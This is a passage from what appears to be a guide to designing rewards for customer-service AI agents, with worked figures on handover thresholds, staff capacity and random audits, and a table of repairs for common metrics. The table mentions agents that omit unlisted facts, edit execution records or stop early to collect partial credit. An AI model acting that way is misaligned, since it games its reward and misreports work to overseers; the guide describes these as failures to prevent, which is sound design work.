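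Suppose a service receives 1,000 conversations a day. The system would get 98% of 650 easy ones right, 85% of 200 moderate ones and 40% of 150 hard ones. With these penalties, it hands over only the hard cases. A cautious manager might increase the penalty for a missed handover to 30, which raises the threshold to 88%, so the system hands over the moderate cases as well.

This may leave customers worse off, because staff have limited time. Suppose they can deal properly with 200 cases a day, and at that load they solve 90% of the problems the system would have got wrong. With 350 cases, they have to rush and solve only half.

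| Cases handed over | Handovers | Failures the system keeps | Failures staff don't solve | Total failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 133 | 0 | 133 |
| Hard | 150 | 43 | 9 | 52 |
| Hard and moderate | 350 | 13 | 60 | 73 |

Handing over the moderate cases would help only if staff still solved more than about 68% of the problems in the longer queue. A needless handover therefore takes up staff time and draws attention away from customers who need help. The team can raise N as the queue grows, or set a daily limit and have the system hand over the cases it is least likely to get right. With a limit of 200, the system would hand over all the hard cases and 50 of the moderate ones, and total failures would fall to about 45.

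The penalty for a missed handover works only if somebody discovers the mistake. If just 10% of these mistakes are discovered, a penalty of 20 becomes an average penalty of 2. The threshold falls to 33%, and the system keeps even the hard cases. The team can correct for this by auditing a random 10% of the cases the system kept and applying a penalty of 200 for each mistake it finds. The average then returns to 20, assuming the audit is reliable and is the only source of penalties. Rare, large penalties make training less stable, so a larger audit with smaller penalties is better if the team has the resources for it.

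### Where to start with each metric

The table lists a first repair for each common metric. After making a repair, the team should rerun the disclosure test on the complete reward.

| Metric | First repair | How the repair can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Few complaints | Score the failure rate in a random audit of silent cases | The audit is too small to find rare, serious failures |
| Annotator approval | Show raters and the reward model the evidence, and score separate claims | The evidence doesn't settle the claim, or the agent omits something that nobody listed |
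| User satisfaction | Ask for the rating after the outcome, or simulate the outcome | The user never discovers the harm, or never acts on the advice |
| Containment or resolution rate | Stop counting silence as success, and check company records and later contacts | Customers return through a channel that the company doesn't track |
| Low escalation rate | Charge for both missed and needless handovers | Missed handovers stay hidden, or staff receive more cases than they can handle |
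| Task completion | Check the report against the execution record, and pay for verified partial work | The agent can edit the record, or partial credit makes it stop early |
| Penalties for admitted faults | Remove the penalty on admissions, and reward honesty in a separate report | The team later uses the reports to punish the main answer |
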